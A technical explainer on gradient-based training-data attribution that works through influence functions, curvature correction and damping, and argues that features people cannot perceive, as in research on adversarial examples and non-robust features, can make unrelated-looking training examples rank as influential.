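# Features people cannot see in gradient-based training-data attribution

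## The puzzle of influential training examples that look unrelated

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example in a machine-learning model's training set contributed to a particular output. This target output, which many papers call the query, might be a classifier's label for a photograph, a paragraph from a language model or a piece of generated music. Attribution methods score every training example, and the highest-scoring ones often look nothing like the target output. One possible explanation comes from research on image classifiers, which can learn patterns that people do not perceive.

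The mismatch already appears in the paper that brought influence functions, the best-known attribution method, into deep learning. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. One was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, an older kind of model that here classified a new image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the training images. The other was Inception v3, a deep neural network in which they retrained only the top layer. They then estimated how much each training image had helped or hurt each model's prediction on one fish photograph that both had labelled correctly.

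For the support vector machine, a training image's influence fell as its pixel distance from the test image grew, and distant images had almost none. Fish close to the test image mostly helped, and dogs mostly hurt. For Inception, pixel distance predicted influence much less well. Both fish and dogs could help or hurt, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs.

This comparison supports only limited conclusions, because it rests on a single test photograph and pixel distance is a crude measure of what a person would call similar. The two images that helped Inception most showed the distinctive look of clownfish, which people recognise at once regardless of pixel distance. The helpful dog images may have helped by contrast, since the model was choosing between two classes, and Koh and Liang describe the model as treating these dogs as very different from the test fish. Still,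 the two models relied on quite different training images to reach the same correct answer, and raw resemblance would not have identified the ones that mattered for the deep network.

Music generators show a similar gap. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a recording's similarity to a generated piece aligned poorly with its influence on average, although the two agreed on the most influential recordings. This agreement matters because people look at the top of the ranking.

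### The counterfactual question and the formula

Training-data attribution is meant to estimate how a model's output would have changed if a given example had not been in the training set. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong version of this counterfactual for generated items, in which removing the influential examples should stop the model from producing the same item. The direct test is to leave the example out, train again and compare the outputs. Testing each of millions of examples this way would take millions of training runs, so attribution methods estimate the change from the model that already exists.

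People have reasons to expect influential training examples to resemble the model's answer, even though influence doesn't require resemblance. Anthropic reasoned that if a language model answered by splicing together training sequences, the influential sequences should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. If the model had instead learned more abstract concepts, they should at least share a theme with it. A reader could see why a sequence ranked high in either case, so influential sequences that look unrelated are puzzling.

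The estimate starts from the loss gradient. A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Its loss on an example measures how wrong it is on that example. For example, a language model's loss is large when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The loss gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Together, the entries give the direction that would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, a small training step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other. For a generated item, researchers compute the gradient of the loss by treating the item as the correct answer.

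Write $z$ for a training example, $z'$ for the target output, $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on $z$. Training on $n$ examples finds the values $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The parameters shift by some amount $\Delta$ to a new minimum, where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

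$$\nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0.$$

The gradient of $R$ was already zero at $\hat\theta$, so for a small shift the first term is roughly $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at $\hat\theta$, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$. The loss on the target output then changes by its own gradient multiplied by $\Delta$. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so removal changes the target loss by about $1/n$ times

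$$I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function. It multiplies the target gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient, in that order, and the transpose $\top$ on the target gradient makes the product a single number. With this sign, a positive score means that $z$ helped, because the loss on the target output would be higher without it. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they measured the effect of giving $z$ more weight, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, keeps their version. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use the positive form in *Under the Influence* and explain the difference. The positive form is convenient because sorting scores from highest to lowest puts the most helpful examples first.

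Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ corrects for curvature. The rest of the training data constrain the parameters more tightly in some directions than in others, and a single example can move them further where the constraint is weaker. Suppose a model has two parameters and its Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and ¼. Let the target gradient be (1, 1), and let training examples A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product with the target gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B. The correction divides the first component by 4 and multiplies the second by 4, so A's score falls to 0.5 and B's rises to 4.

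This correction can show that a training example is harmful even when it resembles the test example. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to separate handwritten 1s from 7s by their pixels. When they left out the correction, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7. With the correction, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful. Influence can therefore differ from resemblance even without a deep network or a pattern people cannot see, so simpler explanations are worth considering before more exotic ones.

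The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out. A common repair adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. With that repair, Koh and Liang compared the estimates for the 100 most influential training images with the results of actual retraining, in a small image network that had not finished converging, and found a correlation of 0.86. The network had 2,616 parameters. For a model with a billion, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries, and nobody can invert it. The methods in common use therefore simplify:

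- The plain gradient product drops the curvature correction and multiplies the two gradients directly.
- Cosine similarity divides that product by the lengths of both gradients, so that only the angle between them counts.
- TracIn adds up plain products from several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), each weighted by the size of the training steps at that point.
- TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and reweights their product using the gradients of the whole training set.
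- K-FAC keeps the curvature correction but approximates the Hessian layer by layer, from much smaller matrices.

### Two meanings of "imperceptible"

An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a model's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed these failures to patterns that classifiers learn because they help predict the label. Earlier researchers had tended to regard the failures as aberrations caused by the large number of dimensions in an image or by statistical accidents in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that classifiers are trained only for accuracy, so they use any signal that predicts the label, not just familiar ones such as a tail or ears. Some of these signals are non-robust features,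 which predict the label in natural data but can be reversed by a tiny, chosen change to the input. In their experiments, classifiers that could learn only from such features still did well on ordinary test photographs.

Not every adversarial example exploits real patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes properties for telling apart those that do and those that do not.

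Non-robust features are defined by their fragility. That people cannot make sense of them is a separate claim, which has some support from pictures of what networks respond to. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) mapped how the loss changes with each pixel of an image. The maps look like noise for standard networks, but they line up with features people notice for adversarially trained networks, whose training includes worst-case small changes to the images. However, these maps show gradients with respect to the input, while attribution compares gradients with respect to the parameters, which do not form a picture that people could inspect.

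People can miss a pattern because it is too faint to perceive, like a change of a fraction of a shade spread over thousands of pixels, or because they don't recognise a visible pattern as relevant. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives background and lighting as examples of the second case. A photograph may be influential because of an accidental match in either, while a person compares only the animals. The term "hidden feature" covers both cases, and non-robust features are one kind of hidden feature.

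For text, the only serious candidate is a pattern in plain view, because readers can see every word and letters can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts. But readers may not realize that a habit of punctuation, a slight preference among synonyms or the layout of an answer matters to the model. For example, in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true-or-false, lettered options and structured data. Gradients from different benchmarks aligned when the answers had the same kind of format, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had almost no alignment. Readers can see that an answer is a single letter, but someone looking for the source of a model's general knowledge would be unlikely to count that as a connection.

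Evidence from adversarial examples that image classifiers use faint patterns therefore doesn't directly support a claim about language models. The claim about language models is also more modest than the one about image classifiers, because people can see the patterns in text once they think to look for them. For example, a reader who knows what Kim and colleagues found can check the answer format at a glance.

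### The argument in steps

Put together, the two lines of research suggest an explanation for the puzzling rankings:

1. Trained models use hidden features. This premise is empirical, and the evidence for it has to come from the kind of model and data in question.
2. A hidden feature that a model uses helps to shape the loss gradients of the training examples that carry it, and likewise the gradient of a target output that carries it. That such a feature can enter both gradients is a matter of mathematics. How large a part of them it makes up is empirical.
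3. Gradient-based attribution scores a training example by comparing its loss gradient with that of the target output. This is mathematical, and true by construction of the methods.
4. Therefore a training example may rank high even though it shares only hidden features with the target output. The possibility follows from the premises. How often it happens is empirical.

Shared hidden features may explain why a training example that looks unrelated to the target output is influential. They don't by themselves explain why it would rank above examples that visibly resemble the output, because those examples will usually share hidden features with it too. An example that shares only the hidden features could rank higher if the hidden feature were much stronger in it than in the lookalikes, or if the model already fitted the lookalikes so well that their gradients had shrunk to almost nothing.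 Both are plausible, but neither follows from the premises. The argument needs an additional assumption of this kind to explain why unrelated-looking examples appear at the top of a ranking and not just occasionally further down.

Other causes, including large gradients, indirect relevance that a patient reader could work out, and estimation error, can produce the same odd-looking list. Sindlinger and colleagues note more generally that a high score may come from a feature that merely occurs alongside the one under study. If hidden features explain a strange example's high rank, the example may well have shaped the output, and retraining without it should change the result. Retraining should change little if the score is an estimation error. A changed result would still not show which feature had carried the influence.

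No published paper appears to make this whole argument, which combines research on adversarial examples with research on attribution. Ilyas and colleagues did not make it; they studied why classifiers are vulnerable to small changes. Others have connected the two fields for different purposes. Koh and Liang used influence functions to design invisible changes to training images that change a model's prediction for another image. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) draws on research into adversarial attacks to suggest that the gradient of the training loss may be a poor choice for attribution.

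The nearest precursor is a study of transfer learning, the practice of adapting a trained network to a new task. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) built on Ilyas and colleagues' observation that standard networks use features that seem patternless to people. They used influence functions to compare standard and adversarially trained networks, and found that the most influential training images look more like the test image when the network is adversarially trained, as the argument predicts. They wanted to explain why adversarially trained networks adapt so well to new tasks, and took this as a sign that these networks represent images in a more human way. They did not work out how a hidden feature would affect the ranking through the gradients.

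## The mathematics of how a hidden feature affects attribution

The plain gradient product comes from a single training step, as Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, the paper that introduced TracIn. A step of size $\eta$ on training example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$. If the step is small, the loss on the target output $z'$ falls by about

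$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the step lowers the loss on the target when the product is positive and raises it when the product is negative. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

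### Visible and hidden parts of the product

In a linear model the product is easy to take apart. The model predicts $w^{\top}x$ for an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and its squared loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w^{\top}x-y)^2$. Write $e=w^{\top}x-y$ for the error. The loss gradient is then $e\,x$, the input scaled by the error, and the product for a training example and a target is

$$(e'x')^{\top}(e\,x)=e\,e'\,(x'^{\top}x).$$

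The score is zero if the model fits either example perfectly. If the model's prediction is too high on one example and too low on the other, shared features make the training example harmful.

Now divide the input into a part $v$ that a person would notice and a part $h$ that a person would not. The score becomes

$$e\,e'\,(v'^{\top}v+h'^{\top}h).$$

Someone comparing the two examples by eye can judge only the first term. If that term is zero, the hidden term makes up the entire score.

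For a faint pattern in raw pixels, however, the hidden term is usually tiny. If two images share a pattern that shifts every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, the hidden term is $0.01^2=0.0001$ per pixel. A shared visible contrast of 25% contributes 0.0625 per pixel, 625 times as much. A pattern this faint can dominate only if the visible terms happen to cancel or something amplifies it, such as the network's layers or the curvature correction.

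### Layers and the neural tangent kernel

A layer of a network multiplies its incoming activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. Training then works backwards from the loss to find how the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. Call these backpropagated errors $b$. The gradient for the weight matrix is $b\,a^{\top}$, and Garima and colleagues showed that the product of two such gradients is

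$$(b'^{\top}b)\,(a'^{\top}a).$$

The original purpose of this formula was speed. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but the formula needs only two dot products between vectors of 1,000 numbers. As in the linear case, one factor measures how similar the errors are and the other measures how similar the contents are. The product for the whole network is the sum of the products for its layers.

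In the first layer the activations are the pixels, but later layers can turn a faint difference into a large one. When Koh and Liang altered training images invisibly, the pixels moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the final feature layer of the Inception network, the images moved by about as much as the corresponding average distance.

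The error factor can make an example helpful even if it shares no feature with the target. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of their dog-or-fish network, so it amounts to logistic regression on the network's final features. In that model, a dog and a fish have errors of opposite sign, so a dog can help the model recognise a fish only if the similarity of their features, after the curvature correction, is negative. The helpful dogs in Koh and Liang's ranking had this negative similarity to the fish, so we don't need a hidden resemblance to explain why they helped.

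Language models add a complication, because the same weight matrix processes every token (a word or piece of a word). The gradient for a text is a sum over positions, so the product compares every position in one text with every position in the other:

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{t}(b_s'^{\top}b_t)\,(a_s'^{\top}a_t).$$

Two texts on unrelated subjects could score high because of a few positions, such as the points where each begins a numbered list.

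For a network with a single output $f$, the chain rule separates the errors from everything else. The gradient product is the slope of the loss at each of the two outputs, multiplied together and then by

$$\Theta(x',x)=\nabla_\theta f(x')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

This last factor is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a parameter change that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. In a linear model, it reduces to $x'^{\top}x$.

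Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, looked for non-robust features using the kernel of infinitely wide networks, which stays fixed during training. They computed the kernel for every pair of training images and split the resulting table into independent components, each weighted by an eigenvalue. Each component supplies one feature of the model. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted the labels of new images, and whether it still did so after a small adversarial change to the images.

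In both handwritten digits and photographs of cars and aeroplanes, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Some were recognisable, such as one that seemed to represent an image's dominant colour. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label but were not robust and looked random to people.

This result counts against the hidden-feature explanation for methods that use the plain gradient product. The plain product weights each component by its eigenvalue, so in these networks it gives more weight to the robust features. The curvature correction changes those weights.

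### A worked example

Suppose a linear model has three input coordinates, of which people can see only the first two, and makes the same error, 1, on every example. The target is $(1,0,0.5)$. Training example A, $(1,0,0)$, looks identical to the target but lacks its hidden feature. Training example B, $(0,1,0.5)$, looks quite different but has the same hidden coordinate as the target. The plain dot product with the target is 1 for A and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for B, so A ranks first.

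For a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian is the average of $x\,x^{\top}$ over the training set. Suppose it is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 0.1, which means the hidden coordinate is weaker or rarer in the data than the other two. With the curvature correction, A stays at 1, while B rises to $0.25/0.1=2.5$ and ranks first.

B outranks A partly because A lacks the hidden feature. A third training example C, identical to the target, would score $1+2.5=3.5$ and outrank both. The hidden-feature argument therefore depends on an extra assumption. For B to outrank C, B's hidden coordinate would have to exceed 0.7, or the model's error on C would have to be less than five sevenths of its error on B.

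The correction favours rare patterns in general. Suppose a hidden pattern has strength $s$ in a fraction $p$ of the training examples and is absent from the rest. Its entry in the Hessian is $s^2p$. Two examples that share the pattern gain $s^2$ in the plain product, and after the correction they gain

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2p}=\frac{1}{p}.$$

A pattern's strength cancels out of the score, so a pattern in 1% of the examples adds 100 whether it is obvious or imperceptible. This assumes that the pattern is uncorrelated with the other coordinates. If visible features partly predict it, the correction also changes how those features affect the score.

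Koh and Liang point out that changing how the model treats a rare pattern raises the loss on few other training examples, because few of them contain it.

The K-FAC approximation, which Anthropic used to study large language models, applies the same logic to each layer. It treats a layer's activations as independent of its backpropagated errors, and different layers as uncorrelated. Before any further adjustment, the corrected product for a layer becomes

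$$(b'^{\top}S^{-1}b)\,(a'^{\top}A^{-1}a),$$

where $A$ is the average of $a\,a^{\top}$ over the data and $S$ is the average of $b\,b^{\top}$. An unusual activation pattern gains weight through the second factor, and an unusual pattern of errors through the first.

In work on adversarial examples, Ilyas and colleagues analysed a similar geometry, in which a classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points with the same covariance matrix, which records how much each direction varies. The best classifier measures differences using the inverse of that matrix, so a small step in a direction with little variation counts as a large change. A person, or an attacker limited to small changes, measures ordinary distance. Ilyas and colleagues showed that this mismatch creates the non-robust features in their model. The influence function for a linear model uses nearly the same inverse matrix, so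 the curvature correction raises attribution scores in the directions where a tiny change can fool the classifier.

### Damping

Damping, the constant $\lambda$ that researchers add to the diagonal of the Hessian, changes the scores in the example to $1/(1+\lambda)$ for A and $0.25/(0.1+\lambda)$ for B:

| Damping | A (lookalike) | B (dissimilar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.27 |
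| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

B ranks first only while the damping is below 0.2. Above that, the lookalike ranks first again, though the model and the data have not changed.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, treat damping as a penalty on moving the parameters. With the penalty but no Hessian, their formula gives the plain gradient product divided by $\lambda$. Heavy damping therefore brings the ranking close to the plain product's, while light damping keeps the full correction. For Tsilivis and Kempe's features, the plain product gives a component with curvature $\mu$ a weight of $\mu$, while the damped correction gives it $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ if the loss is squared. Without damping, every component has a weight of 1, so the robust features no longer get more weight than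 the others.

The amount of training has a similar effect. Suppose someone gives a training example slightly more weight and continues gradient descent from the old minimum. After a training time $t$ (the step size times the number of steps), the shift along a direction with curvature $c$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1-e^{-ct}}{c}.$$

For short training this is about $t$ in every direction, which gives the plain product. For long training it approaches $1/c$, the full correction. In the example, B overtakes A at a training time of about 5. The two rankings therefore measure influence over different lengths of training, and A can matter more over a few steps while B matters more once training settles.

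Wei and colleagues observed a related pattern in trained networks when they compared attribution scores with the results of further training. Methods based on the plain product were sometimes accurate at first but became less so as training continued. Influence functions held up better but never matched the simpler methods' best results. Correcting for curvature therefore does not necessarily make attribution more accurate in a real network.

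People usually choose the damping by convention or trial and error. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested such choices by retraining models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the attribution scores predicted the new outputs. In one test, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the accuracy score of an influence function. The best settings varied with the dataset and model. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) tried values from 0.005 to 0.1 in a two-layer network and found less sensitivity. The results of two of its four methods barely changed, and those of the other two were somewhat less stable.

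Wang and colleagues' result is a problem for anyone who wants to identify hidden features from a lightly damped ranking. A rare hidden pattern gains the most weight in low-curvature directions, but dividing by a very small number also magnifies any error in the estimated curvature. If more damping makes the scores more accurate, at least some of what light damping amplified was probably error.

### From input changes to parameter gradients

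Adversarial examples exploit the gradient with respect to the input, whereas attribution compares gradients with respect to the parameters. The two gradients can differ even in a linear model, where the input gradient $e\,w$ depends on the learned weights and the parameter gradient $e\,x$ depends on what the example contains.

If the model in the worked example gave the hidden coordinate a weight of zero, changing that coordinate could not fool it, but the hidden term in the gradient product of B and the target would still be 0.25. A model that gave the coordinate a large weight might be easy to fool, but the hidden term would be zero if B did not contain the pattern. A model's vulnerability to adversarial examples therefore doesn't show that any two natural examples have matching parameter gradients.

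Koh and Liang's mixed derivative connects the two kinds of gradient. Differentiating the loss once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the input gives a matrix, $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$, with a row for each parameter and a column for each input value. If someone changes a training input by a small amount $\delta$, the matrix times $\delta$ gives the change in the example's parameter gradient. The attribution score then changes by about

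$$\nabla_\theta L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta.$$

For the linear model, the change in the parameter gradient is

$$e\,\delta+(w^{\top}\delta)\,x.$$

The first term adds the new pattern to the gradient. The second rescales the old gradient, because changing the input also changes the model's error. An adversarial change makes $w^{\top}\delta$ as large as it can, so it may raise an example's influence merely by increasing the model's error on it.

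For instance, if we add 0.1 to the hidden coordinate of A and the model's weight on that coordinate is 2, the larger error adds 0.2 to A's plain score, while the hidden pattern that A now shares with the target adds 0.05. With the full curvature correction, the pattern adds 0.5 and the error still adds 0.2. An experimenter who perturbs an image and finds a different influence score therefore has to separate these two effects before attributing the change to a shared feature.

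The two gradients are more closely related in deep networks, because earlier layers compute the activations that enter later gradients. The answer depends on the image only through the final layer's activations, so any change to an image that flips the answer must change those activations, which are one factor in the final layer's parameter gradient. The new gradient will resemble a particular target's more closely only if the target's activations contain the same pattern. Ilyas and colleagues' claim that non-robust features recur across natural images makes such matches plausible, but that claim needs separate evidence.

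This derivative does not apply directly to text, but Koh and Liang's method still works for larger changes, such as replacing one word with another. It replaces the mixed derivative times $\delta$ with the new parameter gradient minus the old one.

### Which parameters count

The gradient product is a sum over layers, so a method that uses only some layers misses every feature that appears only in the others. Many methods leave out layers to save computation. Anthropic's study, for example, covered only the multilayer-perceptron layers of its language models, which process each token position separately, and left out the attention layers, which pass information between positions.

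In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) measured how the choice of layer affects gradient similarity in a small network that sorted news articles by topic. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of two articles was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. They argued that examples share more of the model's processing in later layers, which makes it harder to tell which training examples matter for a given prediction.

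One proposal is to use only the word-embedding layer, which holds a list of numbers for each word. Its gradient has entries only for the words in a text, so two texts can match only through words they share. Hidden features can still affect the match, because the gradient for a word also depends on the layers above and so reflects the context. Markers at the start and end of every text also count as shared words, so two texts can match even with no ordinary word in common.

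Yeh and colleagues also found that a few parameters can distort the comparison. Only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases, which are constants added to a layer's output, yet they contributed more to the total size of the gradients than all the other weights together. A bias behaves like a weight whose incoming activation is always 1, so its part of the product depends only on the errors of the two examples and not on the content that reaches the layer. Leaving out the biases improved the rankings.

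Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, disputed the case for the embedding layer. They added wrong labels to the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and retrained. In the larger models, the early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results. For Mistral 7B, the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15% in test accuracy. But for the smaller Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random. These tests measured how well the scores identified bad data, while Yeh and colleagues traced individual predictions, so the best layer may depend on the purpose.

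Vitel and Chhabra's scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with one another. An example can therefore rank high in one part of a network and low in another, and a strange result from one layer may not appear in others.

A method can give each group of parameters its own weight instead of keeping or dropping whole layers. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, showed why this might help in an image generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 images, with 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They generated images that combined the three and checked which parameters' gradients led back to the matching training images. Some groups were better at finding the source of the style, and others the source of the subject or background. A training image with the wrong subject may therefore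 rank high because the score gives more weight to parameters that respond to style.

Li and colleagues learned their weights without knowing the true sources. They provisionally treated the top-ranked examples from an existing attribution method as correct, and adjusted the weights to raise those examples' scores relative to the rest. This improved accuracy in their tests. But if hidden features or estimation errors had shaped the original ranking, the new weights could reinforce their effect.

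These formulas prove that a hidden feature can dominate an attribution score, but not that one does so in any particular ranking. They are the same whether or not people can see a given coordinate. If the third coordinate in the worked example represented a small but visible object that few training images contain, B would still score 2.5, and anyone who noticed the object could see why.

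## Image classifiers trained on patterns people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image classifiers learn patterns that people cannot see. They built training sets in which these patterns were the only clues that would also help classify ordinary photographs.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions start from a problem with two classes, in which each image $x$ has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that its average over natural data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it tends to agree with the label:

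$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho.$$

Now let an adversary change each image by some $\delta$, chosen from a set $\Delta(x)$ of small changes. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst of those changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any $\gamma\ge 0$. The adversary can therefore make the feature favour the wrong label on average.

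A linear feature shows which patterns are fragile. Let $f$ measure position along one direction in the space of images, and suppose natural images vary along it with standard deviation $s$. To give $f$ a variance of 1, we have to divide by $s$, so a change of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction moves the feature by $\varepsilon/s$. In the worst case its usefulness falls from $\rho$ to

$$\rho-\frac{\varepsilon}{s}.$$

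With $\rho=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the feature keeps a usefulness of 0.25 if $s=1$, but if $s=0.1$, its usefulness drops to $-0.2$ and it points to the wrong label. Fragile features therefore lie along directions in which natural images vary little, and the curvature correction gives more weight to these same directions.

These definitions depend on human perception only through the choice of $\Delta(x)$. If someone sees no difference between two images, they cannot be relying on a feature that changes sign between them.

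The definition also admits some uninteresting cases. Goh (2019) described features that mix a useful, robust signal with a useless, fragile one in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. For example, a feature that combines furriness with a faint, meaningless pixel pattern would count as useful because of the furriness and as non-robust because of the pattern. Nakkiran (2019) called the definition vacuous in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, arguing that every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their framework allows such mixtures but argue that their experiments rule them out. If an attack had flipped only the useless part of each mixture, a network trained on the attacked images would have learned nothing that works on ordinary ones. The evidence for hidden features therefore comes from the experiments, and the definition mainly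 helps to describe them.

### The constructed training sets

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, birds, deer and aeroplanes. The network was a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

The first constructed set, the robustified set, was meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Take a training photograph $x$ of a cat, and a second photograph $x_0$ picked at random without regard to its class. Write $g(x)$ for the activations in the network's last layer before the output. Gradient descent changes the pixels of $x_0$ over 1,000 steps until its activations come close to the cat's:

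$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2.$$

The resulting image $x_r$ is labeled "cat". Features that the network ignores should stay roughly as they were in $x_0$, where they were unrelated to cats. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images without adversarial training. It did well on ordinary test photographs and was much harder to fool than a network trained on the original images.

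The non-robust control used the same procedure with the activations of a standard network. The resulting images looked mostly like their starting photographs, so their labels usually seemed wrong. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, slightly more than one trained on the robustified set, but it had almost no resistance to attack.

The two relabelled sets test hidden features more directly. Here Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ for each photograph and made the small change that best persuaded a standard network $C$ to answer $t$:

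$$x_{adv}=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_C(x',t).$$

The altered photograph then received the label $t$. For CIFAR-10, the limit $\varepsilon$ on the length of the change was 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An image has 3,072 values, so a change of this length, spread evenly, shifts each one by about 0.9% of the brightness range. To people, the altered photograph looks like the original with a wrong label.

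In one version the target class was random, so about one image in ten kept its own label by chance. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so bird images were labeled "cat", cat images were labeled "deer", and every label in the set looked wrong.

| Training set (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary test images | Test images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% |
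| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Robustified | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Non-robust control | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | not reported |
| Relabelled by the fixed rule | 43.7% | not reported |

The attacks in the last column could change an image by up to 0.25, half the limit used for the relabelled sets. On a dataset of larger images, selected from ImageNet and grouped into nine kinds of animal, accuracy was 96.6% with the original images, 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

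Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder of the two tests because the visible features in its training images mislead the network. With random labels, an animal's visible shape barely predicts the label, but under the fixed rule a cat's shape reliably predicts "deer", and a network that learns this will get ordinary cats wrong. Ilyas and colleagues measured the influence of both kinds of feature by also scoring the same network against shifted test labels, where the right answer for a cat is "deer". The network's predictions matched the true labels on 43.7% of the images and the shifted labels on 16.2%.

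They also checked whether the altered images simply encoded the weights of the network that had produced them. A network with a different architecture could not use such a code, but the robustified and control sets gave the same results when the new network's architecture differed from the old one's. Five architectures also learned from the fixed-rule images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more easily the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks with that architecture. This is what we'd expect if different networks pick up similar fragile patterns from natural photographs.

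Other researchers have since reproduced the main result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

### What the relabelled sets imply for attribution

Suppose the network trained under the fixed rule correctly recognises an ordinary photograph of a cat. Every training image that visibly shows a cat has the label "deer", and every image labelled "cat" shows a bird. In the gradient product, the training cats' visible resemblance to the photograph should make them harmful, because they are labelled "deer". The support for "cat" has to come from the pictures of birds, through the hidden part of the product.

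In a control experiment that amounts to counterfactual retraining of the whole set, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-rule images with an adversarially trained network in place of the standard one. The photographs and wrong labels were the same, but the small changes no longer contained strong non-robust features. The retrained classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 43.7% to 5.8%, and its agreement with the shifted labels rose from 16.2% to 65.5%. The faint patterns had therefore caused most of the correct answers, so a training image can influence a classifier through features people cannot see.

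Nakkiran pointed out what happens if every label in the fixed-rule set is moved back by one class. Each label then matches its picture again but, by symmetry, a network trained on this set will give 43.7% of ordinary test images the class before their own, so it will call many cats "bird". An investigator who traced this mistake to the training images behind it would find ordinary-looking birds, all correctly labelled.

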